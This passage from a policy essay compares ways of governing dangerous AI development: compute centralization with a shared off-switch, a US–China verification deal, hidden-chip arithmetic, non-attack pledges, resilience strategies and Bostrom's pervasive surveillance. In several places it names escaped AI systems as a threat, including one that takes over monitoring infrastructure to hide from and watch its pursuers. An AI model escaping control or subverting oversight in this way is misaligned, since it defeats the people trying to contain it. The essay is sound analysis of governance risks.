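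Such an agreement could still discourage a government from cheating, because a rival with proof of a secret project could destroy the government's large, declared data centers without ever finding the small, secret one. This would be deterrence by punishment, and the penalty may be too small. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, sites for that many chips would cost roughly $100 billion. In the earlier example of a builder seeking a $1 trillion prize, the penalty had to be about $1.5 trillion. Losing the services that the chips provide would add to the penalty, perhaps by a lot. The penalty would not apply to a private group, which has no declared data centers.

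### One owner for most of the compute

A more ambitious proposal would put most of the compute used for frontier AI under an international organization. It is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority, partly to make it harder for them to prepare for another war with each other.

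The new organization would track chips from the factory and gather them in a few secure sites far from cities. Only those sites could carry out AI research that used more than a set amount of compute, and the organization would lower that limit as algorithms improved. Governments that broke the rules would lose access to the best models first and eventually to compute in general. Members would also share an off-switch, which perhaps 30% of them could trigger together. Powerful states could still bomb the sites if somebody took control of the organization.

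The 30% threshold would make it hard for a few governments to shield a dangerous project. However, the off-switch works only on chips that contain it, and a hidden cluster could use older chips that don't. Against such a cluster, the plan relies mostly on the organization's lead. The organization would have far more compute than any hidden project and could use its own AI to develop defenses. Members would share the resulting technology, so they would gain less by cheating.

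These are good reasons for a government to take part, but they matter much less to a group that wants a system the organization would never allow, or to a researcher who doesn't realize that her experiment is dangerous. And a big lead helps only if the organization can stop whatever the hidden system does. Better AI might design a vaccine within days of an attack with an engineered virus, but factories would still need time to produce the doses.

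### How long would hidden chips stay behind?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries would make all AI research public and deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that under the deal, the two governments would tell chipmakers to supply only licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centers that both sides could audit. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan puts the cost of the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion.

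The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid 1.5% of its 2 million chips, it would have 30,000, enough for 31 clusters that could each complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month. The project doesn't consider this fatal because it calculates that a country using only its hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

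That estimate depends on slow algorithmic progress. Suppose an intelligence recursion would need all of a country's chips today. A project with 1.5% of them could run one once algorithms became 67 times more efficient. That gain would take 1.8 years if efficiency rose tenfold a year and 3.8 years if it rose threefold. It would take more than a decade only if efficiency rose by less than about 50% a year.

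The plan steers companies toward improving AI with more compute instead of better algorithms, because algorithms are easier to copy. But if a company found a more efficient method, hidden projects would get it too, because all research must be public. The two governments could instead share such research only with each other. That would keep the method from private groups for a while, but either government could secretly use it.

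Astral Codex Ten accepts that the deal can only work for a limited time. Once somebody can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, countries that don't trust each other can't make agreements, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. The plan is to work out how to make superintelligence safe before then. In the mid-2030s the two countries would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it, under tight security, to do that work. If the brain-like method that Byrnes expects appeared around 2030, the early end of his range, the work would hardly have begun.

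The deal would also require many joint decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan details how to make compute visible and how each country could destroy the other's compute, but doesn't give the two governments a procedure for making decisions. They would badly need one if better algorithms kept making smaller clusters dangerous, because each reduction in the permitted cluster size would affect more people.

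Other researchers would give up on limiting AI itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Companies would join to avoid losing valuable customers, but a secret builder with nothing to sell would not have that incentive.

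### Promising not to attack

Mazarr's plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would replace the threat of sabotage with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI projects abroad and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare its infrastructure and people to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI.

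The promise is still valuable when training needs little compute, and it may even matter more, because an attacker hunting for small clusters would hit more innocent people. The promise would also give governments one less reason to hide their AI projects. But it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system, and Mazarr says the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem on their own.

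Small projects would make that distrust worse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is secretly building superintelligence, and will join the race if it puts the chance above 20%. If its spies have a 95% chance of finding a large project, finding nothing lowers its estimate to about 2%, and it can hold back. If they have only a 10% chance of finding a small project, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 28%, so the government races.

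A mathematical model from RAND also suggests that governments will still have reasons to speed up. It compares the perceived benefits of reaching AGI first with risks such as war, misuse and loss of control. The model is too simple to settle the question, but it suggests that knowing the danger may not be enough to make governments hold back.

Mazarr is more hopeful because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Neither country would then face a single moment when it had to strike or be dominated. He admits that this could change if there were one profound threshold. Byrnes's learning method might be such a threshold if it arrived as abruptly as Byrnes expects.

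### Making it less important to be first

Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's early criticism of MAIM, has since helped develop an alternative. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for advanced AI no matter who builds it first. They draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines and hardened silos gave each superpower confidence that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons.

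The strategy's two main parts are making the US AI industry harder to disable and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, lists the protective measures as hardening and dispersing infrastructure, building in spare capacity and protecting key people. A new intelligence center would watch for dangerous military uses of AI, and a new agency would speed up the work on countermeasures.

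A government would struggle to combine this strategy with agreed vulnerability. Scattering and shielding data centers makes a surprise attack less tempting but also makes the sites harder for a rival to inspect. If every country did this, a secret project would be easier to hide among legitimate ones.

Defenders can, however, become more resilient without finding whoever built the AI. A hospital that can work without its computer network for a week is harder to extort, whether the attacker trained an AI on a million chips or a thousand. Training that needs little compute even supports part of the strategy's premise, because other countries have less reason to fear that the leader will stay ahead if they can quickly copy it.

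Frelinger and Mueller's approach would be more likely to fail if one developer made a sudden leap. Suppose the leader's closest rival is three months behind, and a new defense takes a year to build and install. If an intelligence recursion made research ten times faster, the leader's three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary research. The leader would also make ten years of ordinary progress in the year before the defense was ready, so the defense might be obsolete by then.

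*Analytical Evaluation Report* makes a similar objection. It also points out that the strategy relies on an intelligence center to notice dangerous applications early, despite doubts in the same proposal about whether governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI. This isn't quite a contradiction, because a military usually has to test and deploy a weapon, which gives spies more to see. But a small group planning a cyberattack might reveal nothing until the attack began.

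Researchers at RAND have not settled whether an early lead would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones, and warns that AGI may let a leader turn an early lead into lasting dominance in ways that earlier technologies did not.

Some defenses could survive even a big leap in AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a well-prepared nuclear deterrent would survive AGI. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its computers off outside networks and have several ways to deliver a warhead, while the attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country could fall far behind in AI without being conquered. But its missiles would be little use against a private group releasing a virus, or an escaped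 AI with no territory.

Resilience may also help in less extreme cases. Jackson (*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026) argues that a country that gets advanced AI later could still benefit more overall if it manages the risks better. Suppose two countries each gain 10 units a year from advanced AI, but the first loses 4 a year to accidents and misuse while the second loses only 2. If the second country starts two years later, its total net gains match the first's eight years after the first started. Jackson limits the argument to scenarios between abundance and catastrophe, so it doesn't cover an accident that neither country survives.

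The United States may be getting less resilient. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to the country's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Fearon thinks the greater danger from AGI may be that it helps individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main example, physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb with glass, metal and a source of electricity.

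Bostrom argues that three features of the present world would make such a discovery disastrous. Police can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and governments can't reliably solve problems that require every country to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Education and mental health care might reduce the number of such people, but halving it would achieve little if one person is enough to cause the destruction. Halting the research would work only if every country did it before anyone made the discovery. The remaining option is extremely effective policing, combined with global governance strong enough to ensure that no country refuses to take part.

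In a thought experiment meant to show how far a government might have to go, Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also discusses the system's dangers.

How closely the argument applies to AI depends on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. If it takes a thousand chips, governments could watch data centers and chip sales and leave most homes alone, as under the MIRI draft agreement. If it takes one gaming GPU, they would have to monitor millions of private computers. A builder could also cause a disaster by accident, without the destructive motives that Bostrom describes.

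Surveillance would have to be extremely accurate. If 1,000 groups each tried to build a dangerous AI and the authorities caught 99.9% of attempts, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1%, they would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 100,000. The authorities would also accuse innocent people. A system that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people each year would produce 800,000 false alarms a year. Police could apologize and leave, so these mistakes would do less harm than mistaken missile strikes. But many of the people flagged would be ordinary programmers and scientists, and some would give up legitimate work to avoid suspicion.

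Abuse of power is a more serious objection. A government that can see everything its citizens do can crush any opposition, and AI would let it do this without millions of informers. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last a very long time, because there would be no freer countries to compete with it or give its citizens hope. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve access to the recordings. That would help against one corrupt agency, but not against a government that controlled all the bodies. An escaped AI would also have reason to target the system, which it could use to hide and to watch the people hunting it.

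It's also hard to see how governments could set up such surveillance in time. Rivals that can't agree to inspect each other's data centers would have to agree to inspect each other's homes and laboratories. China already had extensive policing and surveillance when it banned Bitcoin mining, and the miners still came back. Bostrom's argument could still be correct, because a world might need such surveillance even if it can't achieve it.

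The table compares these options with three kinds of threat, assuming that a thousand chips are enough to train a dangerous AI.

| Option | A rival state | A private group | An escaped system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralizing compute by agreement | Limits large projects, but a small secret one could continue | Makes chips harder to get; the host country's police must do the rest | Leaves fewer powerful machines to take over, unless home computers are enough |
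| Mutual restraint | Reduces the risk of a preemptive war, but doesn't prevent secret work | Makes it easier for governments to share warnings | Makes a joint response easier, but doesn't restrain the AI |
| The Rideout strategy and wider resilience | Helps if progress is gradual; a sudden leap could overwhelm new defenses | Limits the damage even if nobody finds the group | Keeps essential services running, but doesn't remove the AI |
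| Pervasive surveillance | Works only if the rival allows it | Could catch most attempts, but one miss may be enough | Could help find copies, unless the AI takes over the monitoring |
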